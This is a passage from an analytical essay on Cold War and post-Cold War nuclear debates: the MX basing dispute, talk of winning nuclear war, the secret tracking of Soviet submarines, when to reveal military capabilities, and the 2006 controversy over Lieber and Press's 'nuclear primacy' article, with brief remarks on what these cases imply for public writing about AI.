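Podvig believes that the sense of vulnerability was largely responsible for the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s. The history of the MX missile supports a narrower claim. The Air Force wanted the MX, which carried ten accurate warheads, before Nitze published his article, so he didn't create the demand. But after the public argument over silos, no government could easily put the missile in a silo.

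In 1979 President Carter decided to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. An attacker who could not tell which shelters held missiles would have to use 23 warheads for each missile destroyed, even if every warhead worked. Nitze had recommended a similar scheme. The shelters threatened nobody, but the missiles would have carried 2,000 warheads, enough to aim one at every Soviet silo with hundreds left over. Because most Soviet warheads were in silos, a plan to fix an exaggerated American vulnerability would have made the Soviet Union vulnerable.

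President Reagan canceled the shelters in 1981 because of local opposition and their cost. Congress rejected his next plan, which was to pack 100 missiles so closely together that incoming warheads would destroy one another. In January 1983 he appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser.

The Scowcroft Commission reported in April 1983 that missile silos were vulnerable, but that it was a mistake to judge them separately from the bombers and submarines. It reasoned that if Soviet submarines fired at bomber bases from close range while missiles left the Soviet Union for the silos, the bases would be hit many minutes before the silos, and the president could launch the land-based missiles in the meantime. If the Soviet Union timed all the warheads to land together, it would have to launch its long-range missiles first, which would give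 the bombers time to take off. Submarines at sea would survive either way. The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and developing a small missile with one warhead, which would be a less attractive target.

Congress eventually paid for 50 MX missiles. After seven years of public alarm about vulnerable silos, the United States put its most valuable missiles in those same silos, which was a poor choice for crisis stability. The alarm clearly affected where the government tried to put the MX, but it is much harder to show that the United States would have built fewer weapons without it, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and Reagan's election the next year would have raised military spending anyway.

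### Talk of winning

In the summer of 1980 Colin Gray and Keith Payne published "Victory Is Possible" in *Foreign Policy*. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons first if necessary to defend its allies, but a threat to begin a war that would destroy America was not believable. Gray and Payne therefore wanted a plan for surviving and winning a nuclear war. American weapons would attack Soviet nuclear forces and the leaders and police organisations that held the state together. They thought that adding civil defence and missile defences might keep American deaths down to about 20 million.

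Within weeks, newspapers reported that Carter had signed a secret order on nuclear targeting, Presidential Directive 59. It put more emphasis on attacking Soviet military forces and leaders, and on the ability to control a prolonged war. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, publicly explained that the aim was to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win a nuclear war. He added that he doubted anyone could. The full text, released in 2012, broadly supports his account. It called for the ability to fight "successfully" if deterrence failed, but defined success as preventing the enemy from achieving its aims at any cost it would find acceptable.

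In August 1980, Soviet readers had Gray and Payne's academic article about victory and leaked accounts of a directive that seemed to put it into practice, but not the directive's full text. Gray and Payne, like the officials who wrote the directive, thought they were answering a Soviet belief that nuclear war was winnable, and the Soviet press accused the Americans of holding that same belief. Gray later became an adviser to the Reagan administration, which made it harder to dismiss him as an outsider.

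In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered them to watch for signs of a surprise attack. The effort was called Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, copied instructions sent to London in 1983, and these copies and East German intelligence files confirm that the operation took place. Officers had to count lit windows at government ministries after dark and check whether blood banks were buying more blood.

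The documents don't show that the Politburo expected an attack, or that American articles influenced the order. Gordievsky recalled that officers in London did not believe in the danger but reported suspicious signs because Moscow demanded them, so Moscow received a stream of alarming reports. In 1990 an American presidential advisory board concluded that Soviet fear had probably been genuine, especially during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983. The historian Simon Miles, writing in 2020, found little sign in Eastern bloc archives of panic about the exercise, and he thinks later writers have exaggerated the war scare.

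Even if the fear was real, the link to "Victory Is Possible" is a guess. Andropov spoke nine months after the leak, but only four months after Reagan took office. In the late 1970s, before either text appeared, the KGB had begun building a computer model to measure the balance of power. The 1983 instructions mention a more concrete worry, that the American Pershing II missiles due in West Germany that year would leave Moscow only minutes of warning. Talk of winning a nuclear war could have made those missiles look more sinister, but the evidence is too thin to support a stronger claim.

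The clearer effect was in the West. *Negotiating Primacy* describes a backlash in the early 1980s against the American build-up and approach to arms control. Claims about winning a nuclear war helped the protesters because officials found those claims hard to disown.

### What separated the better outcomes from the worse

| Debate | Proposed remedy | Threat to Soviet retaliation | Contact between experts | What followed |
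| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bomber bases | Shelters, silos and fail-safe | Little, until missile numbers grew | Slight | Safer but much larger American forces |
| Missile defence | Limits on both sides | None: retaliation became easier | Regular | The 1972 treaty |
| Window of vulnerability | Hidden MX missiles | High, because of the MX's accurate warheads | Some, but Americans disbelieved Soviet denials | 50 MX missiles in exposed silos |
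| Winning a nuclear war | Attacks on leaders and forces, plus missile defences | Very high | Shrinking after Afghanistan | Western protests, and possibly more Soviet fear |

All four analyses proposed a remedy, so having one can't explain the difference. The kind of remedy seems to matter more. Bomber shelters protect the American ability to retaliate without weakening the Soviet ability, and a mutual limit on defences protects both. The MX and the Gray and Payne plan would have protected Americans partly by endangering Soviet weapons or leaders. A Soviet planner who rejected every calculation in those two debates would still have had to prepare for the recommended weapons.

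Authors don't control which remedy a government chooses. Wohlstetter argued for protecting nuclear forces, but many of his readers thought he was asking for more weapons. Nitze's shelters would have done little harm if they had housed a less threatening missile than the MX, but the Air Force wanted the MX. Bureaucracies and election candidates tended to pick the parts of an argument that suited them, and it was easier to win support for more weapons than for hardened shelters.

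It is harder to judge how much talks between experts helped, because the best contacts coincided with improving relations between the two governments and the worst with the invasion of Afghanistan. The talks may have been a result of good relations as much as a cause. But unlike publication alone, they allowed a Soviet physicist at Pugwash to ask an American why he thought defences were dangerous, argue with the answer for several years and then repeat it at home in his own words. Nobody in Moscow had a comparable way to find out whether Gray and Payne spoke for Washington.

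## Cold War counterforce kept secret, then revealed

While Americans argued in public about bombers and silos, their navy was secretly following Soviet missile submarines across the Atlantic. Soviet spies eventually helped to expose the operation. This case is a useful comparison for the open debates because it shows what the Soviet government did before and after it learned that the Americans could find its submarines. In 1961 and 1986, by contrast, American officials chose to tell Moscow about a threat to its forces.

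### When to conceal and when to reveal

A clandestine military capability loses much of its value once the enemy knows of it. For example, a method of disabling North Korean missiles before launch may stop working if North Korea learns of it and repairs the weakness it exploits. But a capability can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare this problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but keeps it secret.

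A capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, and that rival may be too confident of winning a war. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, warns that this ignorance might even embolden the rival to use force. Yet the capability's owner faces the same problem as Japan in 1904. The rival may doubt a bare announcement, and proof would help it prepare a countermeasure.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it, so that losing it would matter less, and if the rival may be unable to respond. Their earlier article gives an example from 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to expose Moscow's lies. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air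 defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. According to East German intelligence sources, Washington kept quiet about CANOPY WING, a programme meant to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviet Union could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses that the programme exploited.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that being able to track a rival's submarines would be worth 100 to a state in a war, and that the chance of war in the next decade is 5 per cent whether or not the state reveals this ability. Keeping the secret is then worth 5. Revealing it brings a diplomatic gain of 3. If the rival is certain to find a countermeasure and the state has no other way to track submarines, revealing the secret is worth only 3, so the state keeps it. If there is an even chance that the rival finds no countermeasure,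 revealing the secret is worth 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, so the state reveals it. The state also reveals it if the rival is certain to find a countermeasure but the state has an even chance of finding another way to track submarines.

David Allison and Stephen Herzog replied to the theory in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), warning that revealing that a technology works can encourage other states to build it. In the example, a loss of 1 from imitation would cut the value of revealing from 5.5 to 4.5 and make secrecy the better choice again. This risk is probably greater for software than for a network of seabed sensors, which takes years to install and requires friendly coastlines.

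States can also reveal part of a secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests showing a rival what a weapon can do while withholding the technical details. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let Soviet intelligence learn that the aircraft worked but planted false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes adds that total secrecy also has a military drawback, because crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may not use it effectively.

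### Following Soviet missile submarines

Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to approach the American coast to use them. Most had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on the way. The US Navy listened for them with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It bends back towards the depth where it travels slowest, so it can travel along that layer for hundreds of miles with little loss.

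The arrays' range astonished even their builders. According to *The Third Battle*, Owen Coté's history of American submarine hunting, the arrays tracked the *George Washington*, an American missile submarine, across the Atlantic in 1961. In July 1962, an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine thousands of miles away as it crossed the line between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

The arrays gave only a rough position. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how attack submarines used that position to intercept the Soviet vessels and then trailed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. If a trailing submarine lost contact, the arrays and patrol aircraft could often find the target again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following. However, there were few targets. According to an article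 from the U.S. Naval Institute, about three Yankee-class missile submarines were usually on patrol in the Atlantic and one in the Pacific.

Outside experts mostly thought that no navy could secretly trail a whole fleet of missile submarines for long. Richard Garwin, whose public criticism of missile defence had been well founded, called it "inconceivable". Experts had made a similar mistake in the 1950s, when many RAND analysts assumed that the United States didn't know where Soviet air bases were. The Air Force had found many of them, partly by questioning more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Andrew Marshall, who had seen the secret evidence, complained in 1960 that his RAND colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" when they lectured Air Force officers on the subject.

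In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its first truck-mounted intercontinental missile, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack such weapons. According to a declassified history, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them, which would limit the damage from a Soviet attack but not disarm the Soviet Union. Long and Green think intercepted radio messages helped the Americans find the launchers, but the results remain classified. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires their research but expects critics to object that it often relies on words like "likely" and "could have". The evidence on submarines is much firmer, at least until the late 1970s.

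### What Moscow knew

American officials had dropped hints from the start. In 1964 Rear Admiral E. B. Hooper told a congressional hearing that the navy had "a very good capability to counter submarines". In 1965 Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the navy, explained that American submarines were so much quieter than Soviet ones because engineers had examined every piece of machinery and how it was mounted. When a questioner asked whether the Soviets might do the same, Morse said they would, because there was "no real magic" in the technology.

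Soviet analysts may have read this testimony, but Soviet shipyards didn't act on it for years. The submarines that entered service from 1968 were still noisy, and by some measures the American advantage grew. Soviet leaders may not have believed the hints, may have lacked the engineering to build quieter submarines, or may have had other priorities.

The Soviet Union had better evidence by then. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, began selling it cipher keys in the late 1960s and ran a small spy ring until the FBI arrested him in 1985. Green and Long write that a spy ring revealed the tracking to Moscow, that the Soviets then took countermeasures, and that the United States took years to recover some of what it had lost. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End* names Walker's ring as the source and says the American advantage in quietness began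 to shrink in the mid-1970s.

From 1973 the Soviet navy responded by deploying Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The submarines no longer had to pass the seabed arrays and could stay in the defended bastions that Russia still uses. Arctic conditions also helped. USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* notes that moving ice and marine life make noise that interferes with passive sonar.

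The Soviets took longer to build quieter submarines. American naval engineers had staked their reputations on the Delta submarines being quiet, and were embarrassed in 1976 to find that they weren't. The Victor III attack submarine of 1978 was the first to be quieter than the Americans expected. By the mid-1980s the Akula class was nearly as quiet as American submarines, helped by milling machines bought from the Japanese company Toshiba that could cut better propellers.

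Walker's spying probably doesn't explain all of this. Soviet designers started work on the Delta's missile in the mid-1960s, before he offered his services, and a longer-range missile is useful to any navy. For twenty years, American officials had also expected Soviet submarines to get quieter. His information more likely made both changes seem urgent.

Published Soviet writing is a poor guide to what the leadership had learned. McConnell (1985), in *A Possible Change in Soviet Views on the Prospects for Anti-Submarine Warfare*, found that from the early 1970s Soviet publications stressed that submarines could hide well and that hunting them was becoming uneconomic. The tone apparently changed only in the summer of 1982, long after Walker's first deliveries. An American who relied on those texts would have thought the Soviets complacent when they were already moving their submarines to safer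 waters.

### Whether ignorance kept the peace

Someone who favours secrecy could point out that the United States threatened Soviet submarines for more than a decade without provoking a war or, for much of that time, a serious countermeasure. If Moscow had known in 1968 that American submarines were following its own, it might have put its other missiles on a more dangerous alert.

But when Moscow did find out, it didn't attack, and no one has shown that the threat to its submarines made it rush to adopt launch on warning. It moved the submarines, guarded them and made them quieter. Those changes helped crisis stability by making a disarming strike harder. They also set off an expensive American response, including a plan for 100 attack submarines and the design of a new class, Seawolf, to hunt in Soviet waters. On this evidence, secrecy mostly delayed the Soviet reaction.

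Moscow could be patient because by 1970 it had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles, so losing every submarine on patrol would not have disarmed it. A country like Britain, with a single submarine at sea, would find it harder to stay calm. The Soviet Union also seems to have learned of the problem gradually and in peacetime. If it had discovered during a crisis that American submarines were trailing its own, it would have had no time to build anything in response, and a frightened government might have used the weapons it could still fire.

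A secret advantage can also make a country bolder. According to Long and Green, Kennedy ordered a first-strike plan after satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had almost no working missile force. He never carried it out, but the Soviets' ignorance of the American advantage did not restrain him.

### Gilpatric's speech and Cuba

Roswell Gilpatric announced the American lead on 21 October 1961, speaking for the Pentagon to a business audience in Virginia. He listed some 600 heavy bombers and six missile submarines, and said that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He did not say that satellites had counted the Soviet missiles, so the speech revealed what Washington knew while protecting its source, much as Holmes recommends.

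In May 1962 Nikita Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. Roger Hilsman, who ran intelligence at the State Department under Kennedy, later linked that decision to Washington's public exposure of Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles. Khrushchev had used the boasts to put pressure on the West over Berlin, and after the exposure he could no longer bluff allies, neutral countries or his critics in China. He had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles, so the 40 launchers he planned to put in Cuba would have been a quick and cheap way to catch up. In his memoirs he said that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power as well as protecting Cuba. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), count the American attempt to intimidate him among the causes of the crisis.

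One argument against is that Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, so Gilpatric's speech only confirmed that the Americans knew too. Another is that seven months passed between the speech and the decision. During those months the United States was sabotaging Cuba's economy and holding military exercises nearby. It had sponsored the failed Bay of Pigs invasion a year earlier, and Khrushchev had good reason to expect another attempt. The United States was also installing Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and Khrushchev may simply have wanted to subject the Americans to what he saw as the same threat.

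Defending Cuba does not fully explain the missile deployment, however, because Soviet troops and short-range weapons would have served that purpose without missiles able to reach Washington. Missile inferiority was probably one of Khrushchev's main motives, and it would have existed without the speech. But Gilpatric ended the bluff that had made that inferiority bearable. The speech is therefore a plausible contributing cause, though nobody can show that Khrushchev would have kept missiles out of Cuba without it.

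The benefits of the speech are no easier to prove. It was partly meant to steady the West during the Berlin crisis, but Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a German settlement four days earlier.

### The Maritime Strategy

In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, published its Maritime Strategy in the Naval Institute's magazine. In a conventional war, he wrote, American forces would hunt all Soviet submarines, including those carrying ballistic missiles. He argued that sinking them would make nuclear escalation less attractive to Moscow by "changing the nuclear balance in our favor". A Soviet leader who foresaw this would have another reason not to invade Western Europe. According to *The Third Battle*, the strategy was also meant to keep the best Soviet attack submarines at home guarding missile submarines, where they couldn't sink the ships carrying American troops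 and supplies to Europe.

Perse (1986) argues in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* that the threat did not surprise Moscow. He reviewed fifteen years of official American statements and found that they had long implied an intention to attack Soviet missile submarines. The Carter administration had denied any such intention, but he doubted that Soviet readers found the denials plausible. Perse worked for the navy's research centre, which had an interest in playing down the provocation. But Moscow had already set up its submarine bastions, which make little sense unless it expected an attack.

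Barry Posen, a political scientist now at MIT, had warned about such a campaign in the journal *International Security* in 1982. A war that NATO meant to keep conventional would begin by destroying part of the Soviet nuclear deterrent. Soviet leaders might see this as the first stage of a disarming strike and use nuclear weapons to make the Americans stop. In a later interview with Filipoff, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, he also worried that the navy's moves before a war could have started one that neither side wanted. Missile submarines are easiest to follow as they leave port, so the navy would have wanted to send its attack submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis.

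John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago attacked the deterrent argument itself in "A Strategic Misstep", published in the same journal in 1986. He argued that deterring a Soviet invasion depended on the balance of armies in Germany, where the fighting would be decided before a slow campaign under the Arctic ice could have much effect. He concluded that threatening missile submarines was dangerous and of little use, and that the money would do more good on land. A critic writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) had already called an attack on the bastions with carriers and surface ships costly and "potentially reckless".

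Even Michael McDevitt, a retired rear admiral who helped develop the ideas behind the strategy, called it "strategically dangerous" in comments to the website that interviewed Posen. He summed up the objection as the fear that Soviet leaders would use their submarines rather than lose them.

Nobody knows who was right about deterrence. There was no invasion, but there might have been none without the strategy, and Posen knew of no thorough search of Soviet archives for evidence of its effect. It is also unclear whether the navy could have carried out its threat. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled knowing exactly where Soviet missile submarines were. But according to *The Third Battle*, analysts in nearly all unclassified studies doubted that American submarines could find enough of them in shallow, noisy northern waters. By Green and Long's reasoning, publication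 in 1986 revealed fairly little, because the navy had learned the year before that Walker had already given away many of its secrets.

### Where outside analysts differ

Gilpatric and Watkins spoke for a government that owned the weapons, so they were telling Moscow what Washington knew and planned to do. If a professor had published Watkins's article, it would have contained the same reasoning about submarines but no threat, because a professor can't order submarines into the Barents Sea. The Cuban case is therefore weak evidence that an outsider's article about AI could provoke a similar gamble. The case would become more relevant if officials repeated the article's claims as their own.

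Outsiders also lacked the most important evidence. Garwin and others who thought submarines were safe reasoned sensibly from public information, but they underestimated what the navy was doing. Today's reassuring studies could contain the same kind of error about secret software. Even their firmer conclusions about sensors call for some caution, because SOSUS also relied on well-understood physics, yet surprised people by how well it worked with loud targets and extensive signal processing.

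The submarine case gives some support to telling a government about a real weakness while there is time to fix it, since Moscow responded mainly by protecting its submarines. But Moscow had evidence stolen from inside the American navy, which is far more convincing than an article, and it had ignored or failed to act on official hints in the 1960s. It might have found a scholar without access to secrets even easier to ignore.

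Posen's warning shows another use for outsiders. He worked out the danger in the navy's plans four years before Watkins published them, and he didn't need classified information to explain how Soviet leaders might react to losing their submarines. He thinks the debate prompted at least some civilian officials to consider examining war plans for themselves, but he doubts it had much impact.

Honest outsiders today must also contend with governments that may use public claims to mislead. Mahnken, who heads a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States could hint at breakthroughs that don't exist. He also sees a possible advantage in making China and Russia worry enough about their nuclear deterrents to spend money on protecting them instead of on conventional forces. He lists "leaked" press stories among the ways to reveal a capability. A Chinese official who has read that advice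 has reason to wonder whether the next alarming American study of submarine detection is research or part of such a campaign.

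## The 2006 dispute over American nuclear primacy

Keir Lieber of the University of Notre Dame and Daryl Press of the University of Pennsylvania published an article modeling a surprise American attack that destroyed every long-range nuclear weapon in Russia. Neither man spoke for the government, but in the spring of 2006 Russian officials had to decide whether the article was scholarship or a message from Washington. It is the closest precedent for today's writing about AI and hidden weapons, because Lieber and Press also said publicly that a nuclear power's deterrent was failing. A former Russian prime minister rebuked them for it.

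### The modelled attack

Lieber and Press (2006) wrote in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. They gave the details that spring in a longer article in *International Security*.

The model begins on an ordinary peacetime day. Russia's nine missile submarines are in port, where they spent most of their time. They had made about two patrols a year since 2000, compared with 60 in 1990. The bombers are at two bases, and the mobile launchers are either in their garrisons or in places the Americans have already found. The United States has armed its whole force without anyone noticing.

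In their modeled attack, Lieber and Press assigned the most accurate American weapons to the hardest targets, and the fastest to the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They also assigned at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, because they thought Russian radar would detect these too late or not at all. *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters between Lieber and Press and three critics, puts the attack at 2,890 warheads against 799 targets.

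Using standard unclassified formulas, Lieber and Press found that the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. They added that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that their finding did not make one likely.

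The chance of destroying every silo depends heavily on accuracy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an attacker aims four warheads at each of 250 silos, that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 200 metres, that half of all warheads land within 100 metres of their target, and that 80 per cent of the weapons work. On average one silo survives, and the chance that none does is 38 per cent. If half of the warheads land within 120 metres instead, two or three silos survive on average, and the chance that none does falls to 8 per cent. At 150 metres, about nine survive, and the chance that none does is roughly one in 8,000.

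In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, Blair and Chen (2006) thought an error of that size was quite possible. Public estimates of American missile accuracy differed by 30 per cent or more, and Lieber and Press had chosen optimistic ones. If accuracy then fell by another 20 per cent in wartime, the total error could reach 40 to 50 per cent, well outside the range Lieber and Press had tested.

Lieber and Press thought China was even more exposed. It had 18 intercontinental missiles, kept unfuelled in fixed positions with their warheads in storage. Fuelling them took about two hours, so an American strike could succeed even after China had gone on alert. Lieber and Press calculated that China would need close to a thousand fake silos to be as hard to disarm as Russia. They expected the American advantage to last a decade or more.

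### Where the critics attacked it

Pavel Podvig, the Russian arms expert who later showed that the window of vulnerability had never existed, published a critique on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). He thought much of the evidence of Russian decay was misleading. Lieber and Press had written that Russia had 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. Podvig pointed out that the American totals had also fallen, by 50 and 58 per cent, because both countries were cutting their Cold War arsenals. Lieber and Press had said that failed tests were delaying Russia's new Topol-M missile. In his letter to *Foreign Affairs*, *Open to question* (Podvig, 2006), Podvig counted one failure in 15 flights.

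Lieber and Press replied that few of these corrections affected their main finding. The smaller American force was also more accurate, and the smaller Russian force gave it fewer targets to hit. They were right about this, because Russia's reasons for closing some of its silos, even if good, did not make the remaining ones safer.

The dispute over mobile launchers was more serious. Podvig said very little was known about how often they went on patrol, and it was a stretch to assume they never did. Lieber and Press had interviewed a few experts who thought that at times none were on patrol. Blair and Chen had heard from people with access to intelligence that one or two regiments were usually in the field, and occasionally three. With nine missiles to a regiment, an attacker would have had to find 9 to 27 trucks. Blair and Chen knew of no evidence that American satellites could reliably find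 them, and estimated that between a handful and a few dozen mobile weapons, including those on submarines, would survive.

Lieber and Press had also described a "gaping hole" in Russian radar coverage towards the Pacific. Podvig answered that missiles fired from there could not reach all the necessary targets undetected. Lieber and Press replied that stealth bombers and cruise missiles could attack the targets in western Russia. When they posted maps of missile paths, Podvig tried to reproduce them and found that radars would detect nearly every missile. He wrote on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that their map put one radar too far north and gave it a field of view of less than 90 degrees, when he believed it was 110. He calculated that a radar near Moscow would detect a missile flying from the Pacific to one southern base about 12 minutes before impact. Outsiders could examine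 this part of the argument in detail because radars are large and stay in one place.

All sides agreed that an attack out of the blue was very unlikely. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School wrote in a letter to *International Security* that Russian forces were vulnerable in calm times, when no American president would have a reason to attack them. In a crisis a president might have a reason, but by then Russia would have sent its submarines to sea and its launchers into the forests. Blair and Chen added that the Americans couldn't arm their bombers in secret, because the first bombers would take at least 12 hours to arm and most of the force about three days, and Russian intelligence would be watching closely.

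Lieber and Press conceded that Russia could protect itself by going on alert, but doubted that Russia, which was invaded without warning in 1941, would rely on having time to do so. They were more worried about China. If Chinese commanders dispersed their missiles during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States might think they were preparing to fire them and might therefore strike first.

Their most effective reply to Podvig cited his own research. A draft of his had also modelled an American attack on Russian mobile launchers that were mostly in garrison, and had reached a similar conclusion. In the published version, *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006), he still treated Russian forces as vulnerable to a first strike. The model was therefore roughly right about how exposed Russia was in peacetime, but it was much less convincing as evidence that Washington could use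 the advantage.

### Whether they should have published

The article reached Moscow at a bad time. The American government had criticised Russia in its March National Security Strategy, and Russia was accused of passing military intelligence to Saddam Hussein. In *Russians Sense the Heat of Cold War*, Finn (2006) reported for the *Washington Post* that many people in Moscow saw an old American impulse to encircle or weaken their country.

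Many Russians suspected that Washington was behind the article. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, called it a means of putting pressure on Russia. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II* said many people believed someone had "ordered" it. *Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk, 2006) reports that the strategist Sergei Karaganov suggested the article was meant to make Russia waste money on weapons, or to spoil its relations with China by showing Beijing how weak Russia was.

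Yegor Gaidar, an economist and former Russian prime minister, feared the opposite effect on China. In "Nuclear punditry can be a dangerous game", published in the *Financial Times* on 29 March, he wrote that it would have been hard to find a more skilful way to push Russia and China into cooperating on missile and nuclear technology. He said even Russian analysts "not inclined to hysteria" had taken the article for the official American position. He also complained that it could weaken his own liberal, pro-Western side of Russian politics.

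Lieber and Press replied in the same newspaper two days later. They wrote that Gaidar had not rebutted their main claims and that he "blames the messenger for delivering the alarming news". They thought people should openly debate American, Russian and Chinese nuclear policies, which would require understanding the nuclear balance. A reader, William Stormont, wrote that Russian leaders did not need American academics to tell them about the decline of their forces after the loss of the submarine *Kursk*.

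Gaidar's objection could hold even if the article was right, because accurate news of a weakness can do harm, as Powell's model of preventive war implies. Pointing out that he had not challenged the facts therefore did not answer him. But Gaidar did not explain how Americans could debate their own nuclear weapons without Russians hearing about it. His strongest point was about the article's apparent authority, and a prominent statement that it wasn't official might have addressed much of that concern.

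Lieber and Press themselves expected some of the harm he feared. In the discussion on Podvig's website, a Russian reader asked Press whether they believed what they had written or had been trying to provoke Moscow. Press answered that they wanted a debate in the United States about its own weapons, and named three programmes: a new fuse for the W76 submarine warhead, which would let it explode near the ground and destroy silos; the transfer of warheads from retired MX missiles to Minuteman missiles; and satellite guidance for warheads. He thought these upgrades would push Russia towards higher alert and China towards a larger force. He expected Russia's response to be restrained, despite the loud reaction in the media, and China, which had said less, to respond more strongly.

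At least one Russian headline played the matter down. On 31 March a military newspaper printed an article by Pavel Zolotarev titled "A Nuclear Storm in a Glass of Water".

### What Washington said

On 28 March a Russian deputy foreign minister raised the article with the American ambassador, William Burns, who replied that it did not express the US government's views and badly misrepresented its policy. The government took longer to answer publicly. *Professor stirs nuclear discussion* (2006), in Notre Dame's student newspaper, The Observer, reported that Lieber and Press had expected an official denial, but none had come. Gideon Rose, the managing editor of *Foreign Affairs*, told the newspaper that it was ridiculous to think Lieber and Press's article was an attempt to coerce Russia.

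The Pentagon's rebuttal appeared in the September/October issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defence, called it "an erroneous inference" that the United States wanted a first-strike capability. He argued that the country was making deep cuts in its arsenal and designed its forces to retaliate. Keith Payne, by then a former Pentagon official, added that a country seeking to win a nuclear war would not have retired the MX missile or left its cities almost undefended. Lieber and Press answered that the remaining weapons were becoming far more lethal than retaliation required, and that declassified documents showed that as late as 1969 the United States had plans to strike first.

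Blair and Chen largely agreed with Flory about American intentions. American planners had aimed to destroy between 70 and 90 per cent of each category of Soviet target, which was aggressive but fell short of disarming the Soviet Union. In 1991 they still assigned 69 warheads to a single radar near Moscow. But if Russia left its remaining submarines and launchers at their bases, a plan to destroy most of its weapons could destroy all of them.

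Flory's denial could therefore be true without reassuring anyone in Moscow. Podvig likewise thought Lieber and Press's original article was wrong to call primacy a deliberate policy, but that an accidental capability was no less real or dangerous. Their claim about American motives was the weakest part of their case and probably also the most provocative, since it encouraged Russians to see the article as evidence of American plans.

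### Four explanations of what it did

Moscow probably learned nothing new about Russian weapons from the article. Vladimir Dvorkin, a former defence ministry official, said that it exaggerated Russia's inability to deter an attack but was more accurate about the general decline of its forces. Russian military leaders had publicly doubted since 1998 that their submarines could evade the Americans. Blair had earlier reported secret Soviet computer simulations that ended with the country's strategic forces completely paralysed.

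Russian officials thought they had learned something about Washington from the article. The best evidence is a confidential cable that later leaked, U.S. Embassy Moscow's *U.S. Nuclear Primacy Article Hits a Nerve* (2006). Alexei Arbatov, a former member of parliament who advised Russia's Security Council, told American diplomats that publication in *Foreign Affairs* made the article seem like a "semi-official statement", and that officials at the Council were dismayed. Burns reported that Russian officials knew the article did not formally represent American policy, but many still suspected official sponsorship or thought it accurately reflected influential opinion in Washington. He warned visiting American officials to expect questions about it.

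The article may instead have helped people who wanted more Russian weapons. In April Arbatov called for Russia to raise Topol-M production from about eight missiles a year to about 30. He cited the same figures as Lieber and Press: 39 per cent fewer bombers, 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer submarines. Arbatov probably took these from the article, because he repeated its bomber figure, which Podvig had calculated should be 52 per cent. But Lieber and Press had used treaty data that Arbatov could also have read. Vitaly Shlykov, formerly of Soviet military intelligence, called the article a major blow to Putin's prestige and expected Putin to spend whatever was necessary.

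Evidence that Russia built any weapon because of the article is much harder to find. Russian experts told The Christian Science Monitor that the new missiles dated from President Bush's decision in 2001 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. A study of Russian arms control by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) attributes the modernisation to growing income from energy and arms exports, and to a wish to restore Russia's great-power status. At the end of March Putin held a meeting on nuclear weapons, which some Russians immediately linked to the article. According to the account on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he called nuclear weapons a top priority but gave no specifics, and spoke of keeping them at "minimal sufficiency". He also supported the treaty banning nuclear tests, which some Russians wanted to abandon. A *Defense News* headline of 10 April, listed in the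 Arms Control Association's *May 2006 Bibliography* (2006), read "Russia Won't Seek Nuclear Parity with West".

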